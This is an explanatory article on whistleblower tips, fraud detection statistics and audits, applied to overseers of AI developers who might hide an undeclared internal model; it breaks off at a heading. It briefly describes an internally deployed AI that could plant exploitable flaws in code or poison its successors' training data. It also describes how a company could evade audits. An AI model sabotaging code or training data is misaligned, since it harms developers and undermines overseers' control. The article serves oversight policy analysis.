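# Whistleblower tips as a way to uncover what companies hide, and their use in overseeing AI developers

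## What a tip is and why overseers of AI developers might need one

A tip is information about suspected wrongdoing or danger that a person volunteers to someone able to act on it. A whistleblower is a current or former insider who gives such information to a manager or an outside authority. Investigators have long used tips to uncover fraud, and lawmakers and researchers now see them as a way to learn what developers of artificial intelligence (AI) do not disclose.

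An overseer (a regulator, outside evaluator or other body that checks what an AI developer does) might need tips because it can examine only what it knows exists. Once it knows of a model, it can test the model, read the logs and interview the staff. But a company that wants to hide a model or project will leave it out of its declarations, and everything it does declare can still be accurate.

### An undeclared model

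In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a large AI developer joins the team that maintains the software for training new models. Within weeks, the engineer notices that much of the team's code is written by an unannounced model that is plainly more capable than anything the company sells. The model also generates training data and runs experiments overnight with little supervision. The engineer then learns from a remark in a meeting that the company has never declared the model to its overseer, which has a right to know about it.

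Apart from the concealment, nothing here is unusual. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, increasingly use their own models to automate AI research. It warns that such a model could plant exploitable flaws in code or poison the training data of its successors if it pursued goals its developer never intended or if an attacker had tampered with it. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that employees of both companies fear their unreleased models are too unsafe to release. This fear shows that employees can hold troubling knowledge about systems that outsiders cannot try, though it is not evidence that a company has concealed a model.

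The overseer could not find the engineer's model by itself because a model that stays inside the company gives off no signals to outsiders. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared the European Union's rules for AI with two American state laws and a proposed federal one. A product on the market gives off signals whatever its maker chooses to disclose, because users complain, researchers probe it and competitors study it. Without such signals, Kwon and Casper argue, regulators face a circular problem. A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls under its authority and then compels disclosure. With an internal model, the regulator cannot establish authority without knowing how much computing power went into training, what the model can do and whether anyone uses it, and it cannot compel the company to disclose those facts until it has authority.

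The problem would be acute under the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The Department of Energy could request code, training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but it would have to know whom to ask. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a highly capable internal system for years under the bill, and that only a whistleblower or an eventual release would expose it. New York's law makes large developers register, so the state knows who they are, but registration doesn't reveal what systems they run.

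### How hidden activity comes to light

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* goes further, with the argument that whistleblowing is probably the only way for outsiders to learn whether companies apply their voluntary safety standards. As a general claim that is too strong, since concealed activity surfaces in many ways. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body of fraud investigators, asks its members how each fraud they worked on first came to notice. The answers in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), where tips lead every other route, also include audits, management review, automated monitoring, word from the police, confessions and plain accident. For an undeclared AI model the main routes look like this:

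| Route | What it requires | In the engineer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | A person who knows, and who tells someone able to act | The engineer or a colleague speaks |
| Internal audit: the company's own audit staff check its records | Access to the records, and superiors who pass bad news on | The auditors may find the model easily, but they answer to the company that is hiding it |
| External audit: an independent firm hired by the company checks them | Access beyond what the company chooses to show | The auditors miss the model unless they can account for all the computing power |
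| Regulator's inspection | Legal power to enter or demand records, and a reason to look in the right place | The inspectors need to know which data centre or which logs to ask for |
| Journalists | A source or a document | The source is probably an insider, so this route often begins with a tip |
| Victims | Someone who suffers harm and can trace it to its cause | The model has no customers, and any harm may come late |
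| Accident | A stray file, a careless remark, a coincidence | Possible, but nobody can plan on it |

ACFE separates passive detection, where a fraud surfaces without effort by the organisation, from active detection, where someone runs a process designed to find it. Tips can be either, since a tip may arrive unprompted or because someone set up a hotline and told staff how to use it. An overseer therefore has some influence over how many tips it gets.

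External audit is the alternative to tips that most deserves a close look, because its advocates have worked out what it would require. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of scrutiny. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks querying one system from outside and largely trust the company's statements. At the second, they spend months, read internal documents and interview staff in several departments. Brundage and colleagues write that neither level can detect undisclosed systems or training runs, because auditors can sample only from what they know about. The third level gives auditors access to everything, including records that account for the computing power the company uses, and should catch large hidden training runs. The highest adds unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs and bounties for whistleblowers who reveal unaccounted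 computing power.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended the lowest level of audit for frontier AI in general and the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered the third level very difficult at the time and the highest infeasible. So the audits they thought practical would miss the engineer's model, and the audit they designed to defeat deliberate deception relies partly on tips.

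Work on international agreements has run into the same difficulty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into two tasks: checking that declared uses of large computing clusters are what their owners claim, and checking that no undeclared uses exist. An undeclared use may run in a known data centre, as the engineer's model probably does, or in a secret one. Methods that rely on special chips or sensors still have unsolved technical problems. Whistleblower programmes are simpler and have precedents, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, since it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) favours whistleblowers and interviews for any regime needed soon, because they require no new technology. These are good reasons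 to have a programme ready, though they don't show that anyone would come forward.

### What has to happen before a tip works

In 1985 the management researchers Near and Miceli, in *Organizational Dissidence*, gave what became a standard definition of whistleblowing, in which members or former members of an organisation disclose illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control to someone who may be able to do something about them. They also insisted that whistleblowing is a process that can stall at several points. A tip to an AI overseer can stall at six. Someone has to know of the hidden activity, understand that it matters, decide to speak, reach a body with power to act, and be believed. The body then has to confirm the information.

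The engineer knows because they come across the model in their daily work. Whistleblowers are typically insiders like this. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, and at least nine in ten of the whistleblowers were employees of the organisation at fault.

It is harder to understand that something is wrong here than in a case of embezzlement, where an engineer who sees a colleague pocket money needs no further information to recognise theft. Running a powerful model in-house is routine and usually lawful, and the wrong in this case is an omission from papers that the engineer has probably never seen. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers, the summaries of internal risks that large developers send to the state are confidential, so an engineer could use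 the model every day without knowing whether the overseer had heard of it. The engineer in this case could report the omission only because of the remark in the meeting.

People who see wrongdoing must then decide whether to report it. According to Near and Miceli, they tend to do so if they think it serious, know where to report it, expect the report to have an effect and can bear the personal consequences. In *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, Miceli and Near (1985) surveyed nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations and found that observers were more likely to report when their evidence was convincing and the wrongdoing serious. An engineer whose only evidence is one overheard remark would therefore be less likely to report.

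Much of what whistleblowers suffer is retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, lawsuits or other harm that someone inflicts on them for reporting. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample suffered it; the figure is a range because some cases have missing information. Their sample leans towards famous cases, so the figure may not hold for whistleblowers in general. Retaliation can also be hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed within weeks of the executive objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which the executive denies, and both outsiders and colleagues deciding whether to speak have little means of telling who is right.

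Next, the tip has to reach the right place. An internal channel is a route for reports within the company, such as a manager, a hotline or the board, while an external channel leads to a regulator, prosecutor or legislator. People often report internally first. ACFE found that 32% of whistleblowers who bypassed formal reporting systems went first to their direct supervisor. Half of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers also started inside the company, but at least 83% eventually went to an outside party. The engineer's choice depends on who is hiding the model. If one team has kept it from the company's leadership, a report to the board may be enough. If the leadership approved the concealment, an internal report gives them information they already have and warns them that somebody has noticed.

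A whistleblower who goes outside the company may not reach anyone who can act. In October 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, told the New York City Council that AI companies were being "extremely reckless", according to the Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026). A hearing can put a warning on the public record, but examining a company's servers is normally another body's job. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that even California's attorney general, who may receive reports of catastrophic risk, has no clear authority to intervene when the company has broken no law.

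Even if the tip reaches a capable overseer, staff there still have to pick it out and take it seriously. Beri and Baker note that existing whistleblower offices sift through tens of thousands of unhelpful tips a year. A report from an unhappy employee is also easy to dismiss as a grudge. Anonymity protects the engineer but can make the account less credible. Specific details, such as the model's internal name, the cluster it runs on and the dates of its training, would count for more than a general warning.

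Those same details make confirmation possible. Kwon and Casper pointed out that a regulator with strong powers to demand records did not know what to demand, or from whom. The engineer can supply both, which an overseer would struggle to learn from other sources. The overseer can then ask for particular logs before anyone has time to remove them. If it has no power to demand them, an accurate tip may remain an allegation that the company denies.

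If, for illustration, a tip had an 80% chance of clearing each of the six steps once it had cleared the ones before, its chance of clearing all six would be about 26% (0.8⁶). Making one step certain would raise that only to about 33%, so a law that removed all fear of retaliation but changed nothing else would help less than one might hope. If the overseer couldn't confirm anything, the chance would be zero, no matter how brave the engineer was.

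### Measuring how well tips work

Statistics about tips need careful reading because a tip can fail at any of these steps without leaving a public trace. A route's detection share is the fraction of exposed cases that it exposed first. Its detection rate is the fraction of all cases, exposed or not, that it exposes. Tips can therefore have the largest share of any route and still leave most of what companies hide unexposed.

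Surveys of known frauds can give only shares of those frauds, and ACFE acknowledges that its cases don't include all fraud. Collections of whistleblower stories have a similar limit. Beri and Baker looked for information about colleagues who stayed silent, but could include only people whose tips succeeded. Estimating how often fraud is uncovered requires independent evidence of what stayed hidden, for example from a period when investigators looked much harder than usual.

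Laboratory and field experiments can show what causes people to speak, because the researcher changes one condition, such as a reward, and holds the rest steady, but participants usually have far less at stake than an engineer risking a career. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, pays informants a share of the penalties their information helps to collect. Its records show what a large programme receives and pays out, but not the tips that people never sent. Statutes and bills show who has protection on paper. Disclosures from AI companies come closest to the engineer's situation, but they are few and include only secrets that got out. Calculations based on how many people share a secret can be applied to companies where nothing has surfaced, but they require assuming a figure for the chance that any one person talks.

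## How exposed frauds came to light: surveys of known cases

Two studies have counted in detail who or what first exposed a set of known frauds. ACFE's survey covers frauds that people committed against the organisations they worked for. A study by three finance professors covers frauds that large American companies committed, mostly against their own investors. Employees exposed more cases than auditors did in both studies, but the share exposed by employees was about twice as large in ACFE's survey. A developer that hides a model from its overseer is more like the companies in the professors' study.

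### Frauds against the employer

For its 2026 report, ACFE surveyed certified fraud examiners online between July and September 2025 and asked each to describe the largest case they had investigated since January 2024. A case counted only if someone had defrauded their own organisation, the investigation was complete and the examiner was reasonably sure who had done it. ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402. The cases came from 143 countries and territories, with 43% from the United States and Canada.

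The examiners reported how each fraud first came to notice:

| Route | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Tip | 43% |
| Internal audit | 15% |
| Management review | 13% |
| Document examination | 5% |
| Account reconciliation (comparing two sets of records) | 5% |
| Accident | 4% |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% |
| External audit | 2% |
| Surveillance | 2% |
| Notification by police | 2% |
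| Confession | 1% |
| Other | 5% |

Employees sent 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, while 14% were anonymous. Banks, competitors and shareholders sent a few more. The shares total more than 100% because examiners could choose several answers. Employees' tips exposed about 24% of all the cases, or at most about 30% if every anonymous tip also came from an employee. Both figures are well below the 43% that people usually quote.

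The share of frauds detected through tips has changed little in recent editions. It was 40% in the ACFE report of 2018, 43% in ACFE's *2020 Report to the Nations*, 42% in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2022* and 43% in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024*. Tips have been the most common way frauds were detected in every edition since the first in 1996, so the result isn't limited to one year. But ACFE surveyed the same profession in much the same way for each recent edition, so any bias in who answers would recur.

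The 2026 report's table of losses by detection method lists only 1,044 cases, of which tips exposed 341, or 33%. The table presumably leaves out cases for which examiners gave no loss, though it is odd that this would lower the tip share by ten percentage points. Even in this table, tips exposed about twice as many cases as internal audit.

The choice of respondents matters more. About 39% of them worked as fraud examiners or investigators and 22% as internal auditors, but only 2% were external auditors. If a manager notices a theft and quietly dismisses the employee, none of these people may ever hear of it. ACFE acknowledged in 2024 that some of its findings probably reflect which organisations hire examiners.

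Asking for the largest case may also bias the results. In the 2026 data, frauds caught by surveillance or automated monitoring had typically run for six or seven months, compared with twelve for those exposed by tips. Losses grow the longer a fraud runs, so the survey may leave out many small frauds that monitoring stopped early.

### Hotlines and training

ACFE has long recommended hotlines, and its comparisons favour them. In 2018, tips exposed 46% of the frauds at organisations with a hotline and 30% at those without. In 2024, organisations with hotlines were nearly twice as likely to detect a fraud by tip. In the 2026 report, frauds had a median loss of $100,000 and a median duration of 11 months at organisations with a formal way to report, compared with $150,000 and 17 months at those without.

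The 2018 figures are shares, though, so they don't show whether hotlines expose additional frauds or only bring tips about frauds that would have been found anyway. Suppose that 100 frauds come to light without a hotline, 30 through tips and 70 in other ways. If a hotline brings in new tips and changes nothing else, there must be about 60 tips for their share to reach 46%, so the hotline has exposed about 30 more frauds. But the share would also reach 46% if the hotline exposed no additional frauds and 16 of the original 70 were reported in tips before an audit could find them.

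The comparison of losses also fails to separate the effect of hotlines from that of other safeguards. In the 2026 data, 85% of organisations with at least 100 employees had a hotline, compared with 24% of smaller ones. The larger organisations were also more likely to have each of the 17 other safeguards that ACFE examined, any of which could have limited the losses. The median loss was $100,000 with an internal audit department and $150,000 without one, the same as for hotlines. The figures for external audits of financial statements were also the same, so the gap is as much evidence for audits as it is for hotlines.

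ACFE's claim about training is weaker still. According to the 2026 report, employees were more than twice as likely to submit a successful tip if their organisation trained staff to recognise fraud. ACFE compared the 71% of employee whistleblowers who had received such training with the 29% who had not. But 67% of the organisations in the survey trained their employees, so about 67% of the whistleblowers would have had training even if it made no difference. Allowing for that, organisations with training were only about 1.2 times as likely as the others to have a fraud exposed by an employee.

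An overseer of AI developers may still want a hotline, since an engineer who has decided to speak needs a place to report. But ACFE's data don't give a reliable estimate of how many more secrets a hotline would reveal.

### Frauds by the company

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 cases of alleged corporate fraud, including Enron and WorldCom. They started from 2,171 lawsuits that investors filed under federal securities law between 1996 and 2004, and kept the 501 that involved American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then removed suits that judges had dismissed, settlements below $3 million, cases where the wrongdoing lay with an outside bank or analyst rather than the company, and cases that companies had probably settled only to avoid bad publicity. Most of the companies in the final sample settled without admitting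 anything, so these remain allegations of fraud.

To find out who had exposed each fraud, Dyck and colleagues read about 800 news articles per case. A law student and at least one of the professors classified each case independently, and the professors reviewed every case again a year later. They also checked share prices, which fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the date they had picked as the day the fraud came to light.

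The professors tried to identify whoever set events in motion, who was sometimes not the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive the media made famous. Short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, rarely identify themselves, so the professors credited them when bets against a company's shares had been unusually high in the three months before the news broke. They assigned 22 cases to short sellers, 17 of them by this inference.

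Management or the board revealed 64 of the 216 frauds, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. Dyck and colleagues left these cases out of their main shares. The last column below includes them so that it can be compared with ACFE's figures.

| Who first exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 not revealed by management or the board | Share of all 216 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 12.0% |
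| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 10.2% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 9.7% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 3.2% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Management or the board | 64 | – | 29.6% |

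Employees rank first among the outside routes by a small margin, and no group dominates. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 23.5% and the auditors' fell to 7.4%, while the employees' share hardly changed. The true figure for employees could be higher, because the researchers could not rule out that employees had secretly tipped off some of the journalists, analysts and regulators in the table. They did credit an employee whenever a news story mentioned one as its source, even without a name.

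The professors argue that employees exposed more of the frauds than any other group because they learn of fraud in their ordinary work, whereas a securities regulator or a lawyer has to go looking for it. They also observe that few frauds can take place without several employees knowing. If so, some employees knew of the fraud in most of the 190 cases that no employee exposed. Those who knew must have kept quiet, told someone who did not make it public, or tipped off an outsider without leaving a trace.

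Employees had reason to be cautious about coming forward. Of those who did and were publicly named, 82% were fired, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, strengthened legal protection for whistleblowers. Employees exposed 21 of 114 frauds (18%) before the Act and 5 of 38 (13%) after it. Five cases are too few to show a real decline, but there is no sign here that protection brought more people forward.

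### Healthcare, where informants can win rewards

Money may have made more difference. The False Claims Act, a US federal law, lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over a fraud against it and keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Lawyers call these qui tam suits. The government pays for much of American healthcare, so an employee who uncovers fraud there has a better chance of a reward than one in most other industries.

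Excluding frauds that management or the board revealed, Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 7 of 17 healthcare frauds (41%) and 19 of 135 frauds in other industries (14%). A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.005). But the finding depends on four or five cases, since at the other industries' rate employees would have exposed two or three of the healthcare frauds instead of seven.

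The professors tested other explanations. A smaller share of investor lawsuits proved frivolous in healthcare than elsewhere, which suggests that rewards were not just attracting baseless accusations. Employees in regulated industries as a whole were no more likely to expose fraud, so the gap does not seem to arise because heavy regulation makes healthcare staff more alert to wrongdoing. Healthcare companies might also have fewer layers of management, which would let more of the staff see what executives are doing. Flatter industries did have more employee whistleblowers, but the healthcare gap remained after the professors allowed for this.

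Other differences could still account for part of the gap. Hospital workers, for example, might feel an obligation to patients that accountants do not feel towards shareholders. But the rewards were large enough to matter. Three settled qui tam suits in the sample paid the whistleblowers $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, though they waited five to ten years for the money.

ACFE's figures on rewards are much less impressive. In its 2026 survey, 14% of the organisations offered rewards to whistleblowers, and their median loss was only 7% lower than the others', the smallest difference for any of the 18 safeguards. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a bonus from an employer is very different from a share of the money the federal government recovers. Later studies have tested rewards more directly.

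### Why employees exposed fewer of the company frauds

Employees first exposed about 24% of all the frauds in ACFE's survey and 12% of all those in the professors' study. Much of this difference probably comes from whether management opposed the fraud or was involved in it.

When a purchasing manager takes bribes from a supplier, the company is the victim, so an employee who tells a supervisor or calls the hotline is usually reporting to someone with a reason to act. Most of ACFE's cases are of this kind. Owners or executives committed the fraud in about 16% of all its cases, and only 6% involved false financial statements. In the professors' cases, the company had allegedly misled its investors, so an employee who reported the problem to senior management might have been reporting it to the people responsible.

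The two studies also define exposure differently. ACFE records how a fraud was first detected, so a tip to a supervisor counts. Dyck and colleagues record who made the fraud public. If an employee warned the board and the board then issued a press release, they would normally credit the board, unless it was clear that the employee had forced the board to disclose the fraud.

Employees of a listed company also have more competition in exposing fraud. Analysts and short sellers study its published accounts for a living, and journalists can build their reputations by uncovering a large scandal. These outsiders are unlikely to notice small thefts, such as a clerk stealing from the till.

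If an AI developer's leadership approved concealing an undeclared model, an engineer who discovers it is in much the same position as the employees in the professors' study, and the ACFE figures would overstate the engineer's prospects. But outsiders would have less to work with than they had at Enron, because no published accounts describe the model and its existence might not affect the share price.

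If other routes expose fewer frauds, employees' share of detections rises even if no more employees speak up. Suppose the analysts and short sellers in the professors' study had found nothing, and nobody else had exposed those 43 frauds. Only 109 cases would have come to light by outside routes, and employees' share would have risen from 17% to 24%, though they would still have exposed just 26 frauds. So if employees turn out to be the source of nearly every revelation about hidden AI projects, that may be because nobody else was in a position to find any.

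### Do tips beat audits?

Internal and external audits together exposed 17% of the frauds in ACFE's cases, fewer than employees' tips alone. When management review, document examination, account reconciliation, surveillance and automated monitoring are added to audits, deliberate checks exposed 45% of the cases, compared with 43% for tips of all kinds. Tips are the largest single category partly because ACFE divides the checks into seven categories and puts all tips in one.

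External audits have a poor record of exposing fraud. Some 83% of the organisations in ACFE's 2026 survey had their financial statements audited by an outside firm, and those audits exposed 2% of the frauds. Most of the audits were not intended to find fraud. ACFE points out that regulators often require audits and that they typically serve other purposes as well. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2007), the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an early draft of the professors' study, notes that auditors had a duty to disclose any fraud they found but not to search for it. The professors quote the head of one large accounting firm, who described an audit as a check on the accuracy of financial statements that uses information from the company itself.

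We can therefore infer little from the 2% figure about auditors whose job is to search for undeclared work, as it would be under the more demanding levels of scrutiny that Brundage and colleagues propose.

The study by Dyck and colleagues suggests that the share of frauds auditors expose depends a good deal on what the law requires of them. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, auditors exposed 7 of the 114 frauds that came to light through outside routes (6%). Afterwards they exposed 9 of 38 (24%), more than any other group. By then, a new professional standard had given auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, and the Act had barred them from selling consulting services to the companies they audited and put independent directors in charge of hiring and firing them. The researchers could not separate the effects of these changes, or tell whether the increase would last once the scandals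 had faded.

Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the company as a client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud someone else exposed. The company had usually ended the relationship. An AI developer that hires and pays its own auditor would have the same power to drop an auditor that exposed it.

The ranking of the routes also depends heavily on which frauds a researcher collects. The companies themselves were the source in about a third of the professors' cases. They were the source in 49% and 58% of cases in two samples of companies that had corrected their published accounts, and in 71% in a sample of companies that the SEC had sanctioned. Even within ACFE's 2026 survey, the share of frauds uncovered by tips ranged from 40% in banking and financial services to 52% in the Asia-Pacific region. None of these samples can include frauds that audits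 deterred or show how many frauds went undetected. The professors' sample also misses frauds that companies caught before the public heard of them.

Finally, about a third of the tips in ACFE's survey came from customers, vendors and other outsiders. Customers cannot help with a model that never leaves the company. Vendors may be more useful to an AI overseer, since a developer needs suppliers for its chips, electricity and data-centre space. A supplier could notice an order far larger than the developer's declared models would need, though it would probably not know what the equipment was for.

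## How much stays hidden, and what closer scrutiny finds

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's 2026 survey, which covers only frauds that were discovered. If nine more frauds stayed hidden for every one discovered, tips would have exposed only 4.3% of all frauds, and the survey result would still be 43%.

What the surveys lack is the fraction of all frauds that surface by any route. With that fraction, the rest is multiplication:

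detection rate of a route = detection share of the route × fraction of all frauds that surface

Estimating the fraction of frauds that stay hidden requires a group of companies whose frauds nearly all came out. The collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, created a group that comes close.

### The Arthur Andersen comparison

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud normally escapes notice by studying companies that came under unusual scrutiny after the Enron scandal broke in autumn 2001. Enron's auditor, Andersen, audited about a fifth of large listed American companies that year, and all of them fell under suspicion. They had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to uncover anything Andersen had missed, and journalists and short sellers searched them for similar frauds. Dyck, Morse and Zingales had earlier identified who exposed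 216 corporate frauds.

They compared 353 large former Andersen clients with 2,404 large companies that had other auditors. They counted only frauds that began before 30 November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had foreseen Andersen's collapse, so the extra scrutiny could expose these frauds but could not have deterred them.

For any group of companies, the proportion whose fraud comes to light (C) equals the proportion committing fraud (F) multiplied by the chance that a fraud comes to light (d). Researchers can observe C but not F or d. Dividing the equation for the other companies by the equation for Andersen's former clients gives:

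C(others) / C(Andersen) = [F(others) × d(others)] / [F(Andersen) × d(Andersen)]

The professors then made two assumptions. They assumed that before the scandal Andersen's clients were as likely as other companies to commit fraud, so the two F terms cancel. They also assumed that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former clients, so d(Andersen) equals 1. That leaves:

d(others) = C(others) / C(Andersen)

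Restatements, in which a company corrects its published accounts, show how this works. The study's totals imply that about 51 of the 353 former Andersen clients (14.4%) corrected something more serious than a clerical error, compared with about 117 of the 2,404 other companies (4.9%). Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives a detection rate of 0.34.

Dyck and colleagues repeated the calculation for three other measures of misconduct:

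| Measure | Cases | Estimated detection rate | Hidden, of every 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor exposed or helped to expose | 21 | 0.29 | 71 |
| Restatements, apart from clerical errors | 168 | 0.34 | 66 |
| All alleged securities fraud that led to investor lawsuits | 63 | 0.47 | 53 |
| Accounting misconduct that led to SEC enforcement | 59 | 0.52 | 48 |

Their best estimate, which pools the first two measures, is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. Pooling all four gives 0.38. The professors prefer the narrower pool because a new auditor is likely to find accounting errors but is unlikely to notice, say, that an auction house is fixing prices with a rival. Price-fixing can still count as securities fraud if the company conceals from shareholders where its profits come from.

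### How far to trust the one-third figure

The University of Toronto, where Dyck teaches, announced the result under the headline *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*. The evidence is less direct than that headline suggests. Of the 189 cases behind the best estimate, 168 are restatements, which the professors say are not a measure of fraud. The broader measure of securities fraud suggests that about half of cases surface. The auditors' cases do concern fraud and give the lowest detection rate, but the totals imply only about 7 at former Andersen clients and 14 elsewhere. With 5 at the former clients instead of 7, the estimated detection rate would have been 0.41 rather than 0.29.

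The assumption that scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients is too strong, as the professors acknowledge. By one estimate they cite, a quarter of those clients kept the same audit partner, who moved to their new audit firm. If only 80% of the frauds at the former clients came out, the true detection rate would be 0.26 rather than 0.33. Scrutiny of other companies also rose after Enron, so more of the comparison group's frauds probably came out than would have in a normal year. Both problems make the estimate too high, which is why the professors describe one third as an upper bound on the share of frauds that normally come to light.

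That description depends on the other assumption, that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than anyone else's. If they committed 1.5 times as many frauds, the same figures would mean that about 50% of frauds normally surface. Dyck and colleagues compared Andersen's clients with other companies on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found the clients no worse on any of them. Some measures counted misconduct that later came to light, so they would miss fraud that stayed hidden because Andersen was more likely than other auditors to overlook it. Others scored companies on suspicious patterns in their published accounts, and on those Andersen's clients looked slightly cleaner than average. Dropping particular industries and regions from the comparison changed the results little. The professors also checked Texas separately, because earlier research had found more earnings manipulation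 among clients of Andersen's Houston office, and they found no difference there. Nobody can observe hidden fraud directly, but these checks make a large difference between the groups unlikely.

The extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients seems to have exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, not just exposed the same frauds sooner. If it had only sped up detection, those companies should have had fewer frauds left to find afterwards, but the two groups had similar rates of exposure between 2004 and 2006.

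Other methods give very different estimates. Dyck and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Zakolyukina that modelled how chief executives manipulate accounts and put the detection rate at 6%. That study counted a much wider range of manipulation and estimated that 73% of chief executives engaged in it. Among smaller listed companies, the Andersen method gave detection rates of 29% for securities fraud, 42% for restatements and 64% for SEC enforcement. The safest reading is that a large part of corporate misconduct, probably more than half, never becomes public, though the exact fraction depends on what researchers count.

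Estimates of how common fraud is have the same uncertainty. About 3.4% of large companies a year were committing alleged securities fraud that later surfaced. Dividing by 0.33 gives the professors' estimate that 10% of large companies commit such fraud in an average year. Dividing by 0.47, the rate for that particular measure, gives about 7%.

### From shares to rates

Suppose, then, that large companies commit 100 frauds and 33 surface. In the earlier study by Dyck and colleagues, employees were the first to expose 12% of all 216 frauds. At that rate, employees would expose about 4 of the 100 (12% of 33). The 17% figure would give nearly 6, which is slightly too high because it leaves out frauds that management or the board revealed.

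By the same estimate, management or the board would reveal about 10 of the 100 frauds, external auditors 2, and everyone else together 17. The other 67 would stay hidden. If the true fraction that surfaces is 47%, employees would expose about 6. Across the confidence interval around one third, they would expose between 3 and 5.

At ACFE's tip share of 43%, tips would expose 14 of every 100 frauds, or 8 counting only tips from employees. These numbers are only illustrative, because ACFE's cases are mostly thefts from employers, which may be discovered much more or less often than frauds against investors.

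The estimate of 4 in 100 for large companies may understate how often employees would speak up if nobody else were looking, because it includes only cases where an employee was the first to expose the fraud. Some employees may have been about to speak when a journalist or short seller exposed it. Even so, an overseer would be badly wrong to assume that employees usually exposed large frauds at the companies in these studies.

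Andersen's collapse also indicates how much more people can find when they look harder. Its former clients had two to three times as many exposed cases as other companies, depending on the measure. But journalists, investors, regulators and the companies' new auditors all looked harder at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much the auditors contributed. Researchers have isolated the effect of audits by changing them in some places and not others.

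### Certain audits in Indonesian villages

For *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) ran an experiment in 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java. Each was about to surface a dirt road with money from a national programme, typically about $8,800 per village. Local officials could steal by billing for more rock and sand than they used, or by claiming wages for villagers who had worked for free. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of these projects. Olken randomly chose 283 villages to be told, before building began, that the auditors would certainly come and would read their findings aloud at a public meeting.

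To measure theft independently, Olken sent engineers to dig ten sample holes in each road and estimate how much material it contained. The team also surveyed local prices and asked workers what they earned. They counted as missing the difference between what a village said it had spent on the road and what the engineers estimated it had cost. Some sand always blows away or sinks into the ground, so the team built four short test roads to see how much material disappears when nobody steals any.

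In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of the money was missing. Where an audit was certain, 19.2% was missing, a reduction of 8.5 percentage points, or about 30%. For the road alone, the reduction narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058), and one way of analysing the data shrank it to 4.8 points. When Olken included culverts, retaining walls and other structures built with the road, the reduction was 9.1 points (p = 0.034) and was more robust. By Olken's estimate, each audit cost $335 and reduced theft by $468.

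Most of this was deterrence. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, and villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than those still waiting for their first visit. A survey like ACFE's would not count this deterrence, so the 2% of frauds that external audits expose in ACFE's data understates what audits can achieve.

Almost a fifth of the money was still unaccounted for in villages that were certain to be audited. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but these were mostly poor paperwork, such as missing receipts or a badly kept ledger, and seldom enough to prosecute anyone. The threat of an audit worked best where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken estimated that only about 6% of the money went missing in those villages, so findings seem to matter more when someone will face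 consequences for them.

Officials also adapted to the audits. The auditors did not check who got jobs on the project, and relatives of its head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work in audited villages than elsewhere. Olken found signs that this was favouritism, though officials may also have hired relatives because they trusted them to do the job properly. An AI developer could similarly respond to audits of its main data centres by moving sensitive work to rented computers that the auditors do not examine.

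### Asking the villagers

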